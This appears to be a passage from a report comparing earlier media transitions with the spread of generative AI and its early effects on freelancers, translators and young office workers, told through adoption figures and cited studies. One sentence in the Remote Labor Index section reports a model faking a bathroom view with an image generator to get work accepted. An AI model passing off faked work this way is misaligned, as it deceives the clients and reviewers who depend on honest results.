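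That competition makes employment in Los Angeles a poor measure of whether skills have become obsolete. Britain, Canada and other American states offer producers generous tax credits, and California more than doubled its own in 2025, to $750 million a year. When a series moves from Los Angeles to London, a local camera operator loses work, but the production still needs someone with the same skills.

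## The transitions side by side: speeds, survival rates and how far to trust them

A camera operator can now find work for their skill in another city, but few cinema pianists could in 1930. There are similar differences among all the transitions, so comparing them takes some care. The table gives one figure for each measure.

| | Sound film | Television | Digital photography | Digital music | Streaming video |
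|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until the new product had a majority | 2 | 5 | 3 | 12 | Over 19 |
| Half-life of the old product, in years | 0.6 | 8.5 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 7.9 |
| Leading companies at the start | 8 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Independent after 10 years | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Absorbed after 10 years | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Closed after 10 years | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Independent after 15 years | 5 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
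| Absorbed after 15 years | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Closed after 15 years | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Main occupation displaced | Cinema musicians | Local live entertainers | Film factory and photo-processing workers | Record shop staff | Video shop staff |

The loss of work in the last two occupations is inferred from the closure of the shops. Writers and actors also lost work in the streaming years, but mostly because a production boom ended.

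### Figures that are not alike

The adoption row mixes five kinds of share: new American films with sound, American households with a television, cameras sold worldwide, American spending on recorded music, and American viewing time. The half-lives are based on film titles, cinema visits, rolls of film, dollars and subscribing homes.

Changing the measure or the start date can change these speeds a lot. Streaming took about nine years to reach half if we count subscribing homes instead of viewing time. Sound took about three years instead of two if we count theatres instead of films. Allowing for inflation cuts the half-life of the CD from 5.2 years to about 4.4. The half-life of cable and satellite television rises from 7.9 years to about 15 if we start in 2007 instead of 2016, because subscriber numbers were about the same in both years.

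Only a rough ranking by speed is reliable. Silent films and photographic film declined fastest. Cinema-going, CDs and cable took longer to halve, though each had a period of steep decline.

Quick adoption of a new medium didn't always bring a quick decline in the old one. Television reached most American homes in about five years, but cinema attendance took more than eight years to halve. Photographic film sales fell faster because people who replaced a film camera with a digital one usually stopped buying film.

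### Patterns and their exceptions

Companies that only distributed the old product seem to have done worse than companies that made it or owned a catalogue. The music and streaming columns allow a rough test, since they cover ten shops or cable and satellite companies and 11 record labels or studios. After 15 years, four of the ten distributors and six of the 11 owners were independent, which is a small difference.

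Distributors differed more from labels and studios in how they ended. Three distributors closed, but no label or studio did, because somebody always wanted to buy the catalogue. If three closures had fallen at random among the 21 companies, all three would have been distributors about 9% of the time, so the pattern is plausible but far from proven.

It also has clear exceptions. Cable companies' wires carried the internet, and Comcast became strong enough to buy Universal. NBC and CBS distributed radio programmes and went on to dominate television. Owning production did not save RKO or Polaroid, and owning one of the great music catalogues did not save EMI from its debts. On the other hand, the table leaves out the thousands of small cinemas, also distributors, that closed after 1929 and after 1946.

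When a few people control a media transition, they can make it very sudden or hold it up. Sound film was the fastest switch, and a handful of studio heads decided it. Digital photography was nearly as fast, though millions of people each decided when to replace their cameras. Small groups also caused some of the longest delays. The FCC froze television licences for three and a half years, and almost four years passed between Napster and the first popular legal download store, which needed the big labels' permission.

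An occupation could shrink sharply while most companies stayed independent. About half of American theatre musicians lost their jobs within two years, yet five of the eight leading film producers were still independent in 1942. The number of entertainers in the upper middle of the pay scale roughly halved where television stations opened, but eight of the 12 film and radio companies stayed independent.

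This contrast is partly due to who employed the workers. Local entertainers had mostly never worked for the leading companies, whereas employees of Tower Records and Blockbuster lost their jobs when those companies failed. Photographers had the opposite experience from the musicians, since most of their skill stayed useful while Polaroid and Kodak, which made their film, went bankrupt.

### How much chance could explain

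With only eight film producers, chance alone could move the survival rate a long way. If Twentieth Century-Fox counts as a continuation of Fox, six of the eight survived, or 75%. The simplest textbook formula for a 95% range gives 45% to 105%, which is impossible. The Wilson method avoids that problem. With p for the observed share, n for the number of companies and z = 1.96, it gives:

range = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

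For six out of eight, this gives a range of about 41% to 93% (0.669 ± 0.260). In a normal decade, 82% of the largest British companies would stay independent, compared with 50% of listed North American companies. Both figures are inside the range, so we can't tell from the record of sound film which kind of decade the studios had.

Pooling the five transitions gives 48 companies and narrower ranges.

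| | Independent after 10 years | Independent after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Five transitions pooled | 69% (range 55–80%) | 60% (range 46–73%) |
| At the rate for the largest British companies | 82% | 74% |
| At the rate for listed North American companies | 50% | 35% |

The leading media companies therefore did somewhat worse than large companies normally do, but better than listed companies in general. Their losses imply a half-life of about 20 years, compared with 34 for the British group and 10 for the North American one.

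The true uncertainty is greater than these ranges suggest, because the method treats each company's fate as independent. Paramount, Warner Bros., Universal and Fox each appear in three of the five columns. The Depression hit all the film producers of 1927 at once, and some companies absorbed others in the same column, as Warner Bros. did with First National and Sony did with BMG.

### What counts as survival

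The survival rate depends more on how survival is defined than on chance. If companies that ended up under another owner count as survivors, 43 of the 48 (90%) survived to both checks. Counting bankruptcy or receivership as failure would instead lower the rate. At least eight of the 48 went through one or the other within 15 years, and three of those, Paramount, Kodak and Charter, count as independent at the later check.

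Anyone quoting a survival rate for these transitions should therefore give its definition. The 90% figure is useful for judging whether a company's catalogue and name will still be in use, and the 60% figure for judging whether the company will still be independent. Neither is much use to an employee who wants to know about jobs.

Published studies also differ on this. Birkinshaw (2023), in *How Incumbent Firms Respond to Emerging Technologies*, concluded that the six major film studios of 1990 "all survived in some form or other", but by 2020, the end of the period studied, Universal, Warner and Fox had new owners.

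### The trouble with famous cases

People remember these transitions because so much changed. New technologies that left an industry's leaders in place are less memorable, so they rarely get into a comparison like this one. If there were two forgotten transitions for every remembered one, and the leading companies in the forgotten ones disappeared at the ordinary British rate, about 23% of leading companies across all the transitions would have disappeared within ten years, compared with 31% in the remembered ones.

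Internet banking is a good candidate for a forgotten transition. Birkinshaw quotes a 1996 prediction that the internet would "tear apart banking as we now know it". The established banks moved their customers online and continued to prosper, while most of the online-only banks failed.

Choosing cases by their outcome has also affected the best-known theory of why leading companies fall, which the Harvard professor Clayton Christensen set out in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). In his account, well-run companies listen to their best customers and keep improving their products beyond what most people need. That leaves room for a newcomer with something simpler and cheaper, which the established companies could have made but neglected. The newcomer's product then improves and takes the rest of the market.

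Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory on the 77 examples in Christensen's first two books on the subject. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, explains that they surveyed and interviewed 82 experts who knew one or more of the cases, mostly academics and authors of book-length histories. The results, published in 2015, were:

| Element of the theory | Cases that fit, out of 77 |
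|---|---|
| Leading companies were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements had outrun what customers needed | 17 |
| Leading companies could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| Leading companies floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

The test made it easy for a case to fit the theory. Under the rules printed with the survey questions in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, an element counted as present if any one expert on the case thought so, and floundering meant only losing a lot of market share. Even so, seven cases fitting all four elements is a poor result, because four or five would fit by chance if the elements were unrelated.

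The economist Joshua Gans replied in *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (Digitopoly, 2015) that the test was too literal. Gans would drop the 24 cases in which the leaders were not improving, since the theory is not about badly run companies, and would ignore whether products had exceeded customers' needs. He would also count a company as failed only if it suffered a devastating blow and didn't recover. Baatartogtokh answered that newcomers can enter because leaders make improvements customers don't need, and that a diversified company can lose one market and survive in others.

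Gans has a point about the second element, which keeps the number of matching cases very low. But the base rate depends on the fourth element, whether the leading companies fell, and the dispute makes little difference there. Christensen and a co-author chose the 77 cases as examples of disruption, yet the leading companies kept their position in 38% of them. Gans's stricter definition of failure could only raise that share.

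Kodak was not among the 77, but King uses it to question Christensen's advice that leading companies set up separate units to compete with newcomers. Christensen worked with Kodak on its digital plans and praised how it carried them out, and for a time Kodak had 28% of the North American digital camera market. Fujifilm put more effort into other uses for its chemistry, and digital cameras later made up only about 5% of its sales.

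### What protected established companies elsewhere

Birkinshaw reduced this bias by starting from the companies that led each industry before the new technology emerged. The study covers 58 companies in six industries and traces them from 1990 to 2020 through case histories and 20 interviews with executives. It separates technologies that mainly changed how companies made their products (biotechnology, renewable energy and electric engines) from those that mainly changed how customers used them (streaming, online news and internet banking).

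In the three industries where the technology changed production, progress took decades and the leaders all ended up doing much the same thing. Several big drug companies, including Pfizer and AstraZeneca, got less than 5% of their drug sales from biological drugs in 2005. By 2020, every drug company in the study got at least 10%. All the leading companies in the three industries survived or merged, helped by advantages in getting products to market, such as distribution, sales forces and relationships with regulators.

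Where the technology changed how customers used the product, change came faster and the leaders tried many different things. Their strength was in producing journalism and films that people would still pay for, which is consistent with catalogue owners doing better in music and streaming. Most of the leaders survived, but several struggled, and new companies such as Netflix did very well. Birkinshaw describes photography as an industry that went through both kinds of change at once, which left Kodak and Fujifilm with few existing strengths to rely on.

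Early bets did not reliably help. Disney lost $800 million on an internet venture it began in 1998 and shut down in 2001, and Time Warner's merger with the internet company AOL in 2000 was a well-known disaster. The drug company Eli Lilly bought the biotechnology firm Hybritech for $350 million in 1986 and sold it for $10 million ten years later. But Roche paid $2.1 billion for control of Genentech in 1990, and its three best-selling drugs of the 2010s came from that company.

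The study also has selection problems. Birkinshaw chose industries partly because public information about them was easy to get, and left out photography and bookselling, where established companies did badly. The study covers only the biggest companies, mostly Western ones. The drug companies' smooth transition is therefore probably closer to the best case than the average.

Tripsas instead studied a single industry, typesetting, over a century in which its technology changed radically several times. Established companies lost to newcomers after some of these changes but not others. Tripsas compared three explanations: how much a company invested, how good its engineers were, and whether it owned specialized complementary assets. Looking at investment or engineering alone would have given the wrong answer.

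In typesetting, the valuable asset was a library of fonts, because each new machine needed good typefaces and a company could not build a large collection quickly. Tripsas explains in UC Santa Barbara's *New TM Professor Brings Expertise on How Firms Adapt To Technology* that these libraries gave the old companies time to learn the new technology. When Adobe wanted professional fonts for desktop publishing, it licensed them from Mergenthaler Linotype, whose fonts had been around since the 1800s. The record labels were in a similar position when Spotify needed their songs. One industry is not enough to estimate a survival rate, but typesetting is good evidence that a catalogue can outlast several generations of the machines that use it.

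### How long replacement takes elsewhere

Adner and Kapoor tested their theory of why some technologies spread faster than others using ten contests between old and new machines for printing circuits on silicon chips, from 1972 to 2009. They timed each contest from the new machine's first sale to the year it outsold the old one. The table sorts the contests by the two conditions in their theory.

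| Products the new technology relies on ready? | Room for the old technology to improve | Pattern | Years to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Little | Creative destruction | 3, average of four contests |
| Yes | A lot | Robust coexistence | 7, in one contest |
| No | Little | Illusion of resilience | Never, in two contests |
| No | A lot | Robust resilience | Over 11, average of three |

*Right Tech, Wrong Time* (Kapoor and Adner, 2016) presents the same four patterns to managers, using electric cars, which need charging stations, as an example. The Mack Institute cites inkjet printers replacing dot-matrix ones as creative destruction, and radio tags struggling against the bar code as robust resilience.

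The ten contests can be compared fairly because the customers always wanted smaller circuits. The evidence is weakest in the third row, the illusion of resilience, which people usually cite to explain film's long life and sudden collapse at Kodak. In both contests in that row, a third kind of machine overtook the old one before the new one could. Adner and Kapoor also measured the old machines' room to improve by how much they later improved, which nobody could have known at the start.

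The switch to sound film fits creative destruction well, because sound equipment was for sale and suppliers could do little to improve silent film. Cable television and streaming look more like coexistence, because live sport kept many people paying for cable. However, these labels are easy to assign in hindsight, and five transitions from different industries aren't enough to test the theory.

The wait between an invention and its arrival in a country has been much longer. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer ones sooner.

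Fink, Menéndez and Raffo's *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026) updates this work with 31 technologies, 139 countries and a method that builds on the earlier one. It estimates when a technology arrived in a country from the shape of its usage curve, which tends to rise steeply soon after arrival and then flatten out. The average lag between invention and arrival was 41 years. It was about 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 and about 15 for those invented after 2000. Developing economies also used these technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

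In the five media transitions the trend is the opposite, with sound film in the 1920s the fastest and streaming the slowest. The two findings cover different stages, so they don't conflict. Comin and Hobijn measure how long a technology takes to arrive, while the adoption row begins at about the time a product was ready to spread. Digital cameras took three years from 1999 to outsell film cameras, but 27 years from the prototype Steve Sasson finished at Kodak in 1975. An executive would have needed the three-year figure in 1999 but the 27-year figure in 1975.

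## How fast generative AI has spread since 2022

How far generative AI has spread depends heavily on whether one counts people, hours or companies. OpenAI opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and about two and a half years later most working-age Americans were using generative AI. Television took about five years to reach most American homes. But people use AI for only a small part of their work, and three-quarters of American businesses told the government in autumn 2026 that they had not used it in the previous two weeks.

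### People

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI by late 2024, based on a quarterly survey of about 5,000 people. Use at work had spread about as fast as the personal computer did, and overall use had spread faster than that of either the PC or the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product.

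The next table shows how their figures have changed since. The share of adults comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, and the other rows from the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses the same surveys.

| | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults 18–64 who use generative AI | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
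| Work hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The share of adults who use generative AI passed half in spring 2025 and has grown by about ten percentage points a year, with no sign of slowing. Most of them do so in their own time. In the second quarter of 2026, 54.8% of adults used it outside work, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*.

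Surveys count anyone who answers "yes" as a user. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90% of users use generative AI every week but only a quarter use it every day, which would be about 15% of working-age adults. Gallup and Bick's team found that use at work was rising, while Hartley and colleagues found that it fell.

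### Hours of work

Workers spend 6.3% of their hours using AI, or about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those who never use it. The time saved is about 53 minutes. Both figures are workers' own estimates, and few people could say accurately how long a report would have taken them without help.

The share of hours would pass half in about 2034 if it kept growing by about 28% a year, as it has since 2024, but not until about 2060 if it kept gaining the same number of percentage points a year. Seven quarters of data is too little to tell which projection is better.

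Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they performed, and which of those they used generative AI for. They call the result "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations more than 20% of workers used generative AI, but in only one out of six did more than 70%. AI use did not exceed 70% for any single task. Of two people doing nearly the same job, often one uses AI for it and the other doesn't.

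This will probably change, since workers with more experience of AI use it for more of their tasks. Bick and his colleagues suggest that people make a one-time effort to learn the tool where it helps most and then try it on other tasks. If that is right, hours of use could keep rising after the number of users levels off.

### Companies

The share of American businesses that told the Census Bureau they had used AI in producing goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The Bureau sends its survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until late 2025 it included this question, the closest official measure of AI in production.

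In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the new wording made the share of businesses reporting use jump to 17.3%. The share had risen to 24.6% by the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Later figures may not be comparable, because an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" in its question with "Super Intelligence" from 19 October (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The Bureau's examples also included machine learning and voice recognition, so some businesses that said yes may not use generative AI.

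Companies have predicted their own AI use fairly well a few months ahead. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use in June matched. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The autumn figure was slightly higher.

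Other counts of companies are much higher, mainly because they cover different companies.

| Source | Share of companies using AI | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, autumn 2026 | 24.6% | American businesses of all sizes |
| Ramp, September 2026 | 55.9% | American businesses in the payment data of Ramp, a financial software company |
| Executives in four countries, early 2026 | 69% | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia |
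| McKinsey, mid-2026 | Nearly 90% | 1,719 respondents, over a third at organisations with revenue above $1 billion |

In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) presents the Ramp and McKinsey figures and argues that no single adoption rate exists. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the Ramp figure as more than half of all businesses, but the figure covers only the businesses in Ramp's data. The survey of executives, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues' *Firm Data on AI* (2026), also found that executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

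The Census figure weights all businesses equally, regardless of size. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, 40.7% used AI by October 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers.

That helps to explain why *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in late 2025, more than twice the share of firms that reported using AI. Presumably, some workers also use it without their company knowing, or the person filling in the survey doesn't think their use is worth mentioning.

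### Why it spread so quickly

A family in 1950 had to spend $500 on a television, and a cinema in 1928 had to spend thousands on sound equipment. People could use generative AI on the phones and computers they already had, and the leading chatbots have free versions. AI companies paid for the expensive data centres before most customers paid anything. Comparing the spread of generative AI with that of the PC therefore partly means comparing a free website with an expensive machine, which people also needed to use the internet.

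In Adner and Kapoor's terms, the other products that AI depends on were ready when it arrived, unlike those that digital cameras needed. AI companies also didn't need the kind of approval that delayed television stations and legal music downloads.

Companies have moved more slowly than individuals, probably because they have more to arrange. Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than researchers' predictions of its abilities would suggest, and Bick and his colleagues suggest privacy rules, compliance and modest technical skills as possible reasons. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found much lower adoption in Europe than in the United States, and more use at companies that encouraged it. Most of the figures here are American, so they overstate how far AI has spread elsewhere.

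### Why use is not substitution

People can easily add an inexpensive tool like generative AI without giving up what they already do or buy. A lawyer can draft letters with AI and remain a lawyer, and a magazine reader can ask a chatbot for recipes and keep the subscription. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of businesses that answered a Census question about AI's effect on their headcount reported no change, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

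Customers who use AI still hire people. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting as AI use grew, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies stand to gain from that finding, and freelancers in other fields could be getting less work even if AI projects have bigger budgets.

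In past media transitions, adoption of a new product predicted the decline of the old one only in some cases. Digital camera sales were a good warning of Kodak's decline, but many households kept cable for years after they subscribed to Netflix. Generative AI has so far spread more like Netflix, so knowing that 62% of adults use it is little help in predicting how quickly they will stop paying for anything else.

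### A product that changes within a year

A serious weakness of the comparison with Netflix is that AI itself keeps changing. Talking pictures sounded better in 1931 than in 1927 but remained the same kind of product. Digital cameras took more than two decades to get from Sasson's prototype to something most families wanted. By contrast, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reported in June that most use of Claude a year earlier had been conversation, and that sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks the model carries out on its own.

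*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures this change by testing AI agents, systems that work through a task in many steps without supervision, on 240 paid freelance projects. Most were jobs that freelancers had already done, such as product designs, animated advertisements, floor plans and sound effects.

To choose the projects, the researchers started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork and kept 43 that they could test fairly. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers, bought samples of their past work and added some projects from elsewhere. They dropped projects that were unsuitable or incomplete, which left 23 categories. Each project has a client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

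An agent gets the brief and the files. Human judges compare its work with the freelancer's and decide, by a majority of three judgments, whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In the original tests, the judges agreed 94.4% of the time and took about 11 minutes each, since many failures were obvious, such as an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes.

| Published | Best agent | Projects judged acceptable |
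|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The middle figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In just over a year, the number of projects the best agent completed acceptably rose from about 6 to about 99. Chance can't explain this increase, since the 95% range (Wilson method) is 1% to 5% for the first score and 35% to 48% for the last. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored well below the leader, at about 21% each.

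Better testing conditions account for some of the gain. In 2025 the agents spent an average of $2.34 on a project, and many had an hour to finish. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised their work until it approved the result. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5. Nobody has separated the effect of these changes from the effect of better models. A customer benefits from both, but paying $150 for a job that a person would do for $200 saves little, especially if the customer then has to check the work.

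The customer has to check the work, because more than half of the projects still fail. This checking is hard to automate. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of one model's work, while people accepted 6.3%. In one case the model had faked a view of a bathroom with an image generator, and only someone who opened the 3D file could tell.

The index also leaves out much of what freelancers do, including jobs that involve talking to clients or working in a team, and most legal work. These omissions probably make AI look better than it would across all remote work, because with a fixed brief it doesn't have to find out what the client wants. But the researchers also left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and that omission makes the score too low.

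Even a perfect count of acceptable projects would not give the share of jobs AI could take. The score counts a $50 logo and a $10,000 model equally, and in October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of projects acceptably, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value. An employee also does many tasks that depend on one another. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

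### Four years in, compared with earlier media

The earlier transitions provide a rough sense of where AI stands. This table counts years from each start year.

| Transition | Years in | Share reached |
|---|---|---|
| Sound film | 4 | 60% of American theatres |
| Television | 4 | 34% of American households |
| Digital photography | 3 | Over half of cameras sold worldwide |
| Digital music | 5 | Under 2% of American music spending, for downloads |
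| Generative AI | 4 | 62% of working-age American adults |
| | | 25% of American businesses |
| | | 6% of American work hours |

When all users are counted, generative AI is well ahead of television at the same age and about level with sound in American theatres, though nearly all new American films had sound within three years. But households that bought a television in 1952 generally watched it every day, while about 15% of adults use AI daily. By daily use, AI is roughly where television was during 1950, two years after television's start.

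AI is well behind sound film in cinemas when measured by the share of businesses that have adopted it, although cinemas had a stronger reason to hurry because the studios were about to stop making silent films. AI's share of hours is still very low and looks more like that of music downloads. Downloads grew into a large business, but subscriptions replaced them within a few years. If agents take over most of the work, they may replace the chatbots of 2022 in the same way, and the early adoption figures would then describe a product that few people still use.

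## What generative AI has done so far to creative and knowledge workers

Few American businesses say AI has changed the size of their workforce. The clearest losses so far are among the freelancers who used to write their blog posts and product descriptions. Companies also seem to be hiring fewer people in their early twenties for office work that AI can do, though economists disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI.

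### Freelance writers and illustrators

Writing is a shrinking share of the jobs clients post on Upwork. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at OpenAI and Upwork, compared those jobs with what people do in ChatGPT.

| Kind of work | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork jobs, first half of 2025 | Share of Upwork jobs, first half of 2026 |
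|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Professional and business writing | 10.2% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Customer service and technical support | 6.5% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Art and illustration | 5.9% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Video and animation | 1.0% | 8.6% | 10.0% |
| Web and mobile design | 0.15% | 5.8% | 5.2% |

At that rate, content writing's share would halve in a little under two years. Illustration is declining much more slowly.

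Use of ChatGPT only partly predicts which work clients stop buying. Customer service gained share although people often use ChatGPT for it, and web design lost share although they rarely do. Chin and colleagues compared 63 categories of work between early 2023 and late 2025. In 43, the share of work clients posted fell where people often use ChatGPT for it or rose where they rarely do. The other 20 went the opposite way. Upwork has an interest in showing that clients still need freelancers, so its evidence of a fall in writing is fairly credible. But the comparison starts after ChatGPT's release, so it misses the first months of any decline.

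*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) is a difference-in-differences study of the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. It compares writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in less affected trades. After ChatGPT came out, the writers got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. Designers and artists had almost identical losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. The average freelancer earned about $200 a month on the platform, so the loss was roughly $10 a month.

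Later studies found much larger falls, partly because they measured what clients asked for. *Winners and losers of generative AI*, by Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, found that demand for writing and translation fell 20% to 50% below its earlier trend, with the steepest drop in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for machine-learning programming grew by 24%, though demand for novices generally fell. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites another study in which postings for writing and coding fell by 21% compared with more manual work, and postings for image creation fell by 17%. The figures from Hui and colleagues cover only freelancers who still had a profile in April 2023, so they leave out anyone who had already closed an account.

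Hui and colleagues found that a good record did not protect freelancers: top performers did no better than the rest, and possibly worse. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) uses data up to March 2026 on 49,610 Upwork workers and 2.26 million contracts. Its model predicts how many contracts each worker gets from the worker's profile, including skills, education, reviews and price. After ChatGPT's release, the predictions depended about 7.8% less on skills, education and reviews, and about 1.1% more on price, in the kinds of work most exposed to AI than in work that AI can't do. Clients also moved towards cheaper workers. The changes were small but were largest at the end of the period.

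*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, of whom 21 used generative AI and 16 said it was taking work away. Thirteen used it and also said it was taking work away. One designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI could now make one in 15 minutes. Designers can use the tool to produce more logos, but clients can also use it to make logos without hiring a designer.

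Businesses have also shifted spending away from freelance marketplaces. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, tracked what businesses spent on these marketplaces and on AI providers from 2021 to 2025. According to Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, the marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66% in the last quarter of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, which is a half-life of about 1.7 years. The data begin a year before ChatGPT's release, so some of the decline may be unrelated to AI.

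### Translators

Translators faced automation more than a decade before other writers. *Lost in translation*, a working paper by Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), compares 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became a phone app in 2010. It finds that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. Frey and Llanos-Paredes checked this result with an instrumental variable, a method that uses only differences in adoption whose causes were unrelated to the translation trade. They also found that employers asked less often for foreign languages in other jobs.

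Google Translate seems to have slowed growth in the number of translators, which has since fallen. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that translators' share of American employment is almost 20% below its peak and that their pay has weakened too. Most of the fall in employment share came in the last five years. Newer AI is a likely cause, but that period began before ChatGPT's release, and nobody has yet separated the effect of newer AI from that of older tools.

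### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most debated evidence concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, a rating of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Software development and customer service are in the most exposed group.

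Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure is how far employment in exposed occupations fell short of what it would have been at the pace of the others:

shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

By the same measure, the shortfall among young workers was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable shortfall. Companies hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them. Base pay hardly changed.

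This loss is easy to miss in national totals. People aged 22 to 25 held about 7% of the jobs in the sample, and a little over half of those jobs were in exposed occupations, so the shortfall is about 0.9% of all jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by 6% over the same period.

The type of AI use also mattered. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work on tasks with it. Youth employment fell only in the first group.

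### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that the case for blaming AI was flawed. One rival explanation is that interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and discouraged hiring. Another is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. In February, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates poorly explained a fall concentrated among entry-level workers.

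Their August revision tests these explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The table shows how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Allowing for differences in | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
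| All three | −8.0 |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the gap. Construction, which suffers badly when rates rise, has little exposure to AI, while many exposed office jobs are not very sensitive to rates. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. However, the measure of rate sensitivity is based on years before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 rises affected office work. Leaving out technology companies reduces the gap only slightly, and leaving out computer occupations barely changes it, so over-hiring in the technology industry is not the main cause either.

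Education is a more serious problem, because adjusting for it halves the gap. With all three factors included, the remaining 8 points are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is best at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove some of AI's own effect. AI therefore probably accounts for between half and all of the gap, if it is the cause at all.

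Exposed occupations were also changing before ChatGPT. They gained about 13 points on other occupations by mid-2020 and have lost about 30 since. About 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022, and the other 17 took young workers in exposed jobs below their position in 2018 and 2019.

The ADP payroll sample may overstate the national gap. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial companies and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. Lambert and Schindler, two economists who used online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work explained much more of the pattern than the ADP data suggest.

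### Denmark

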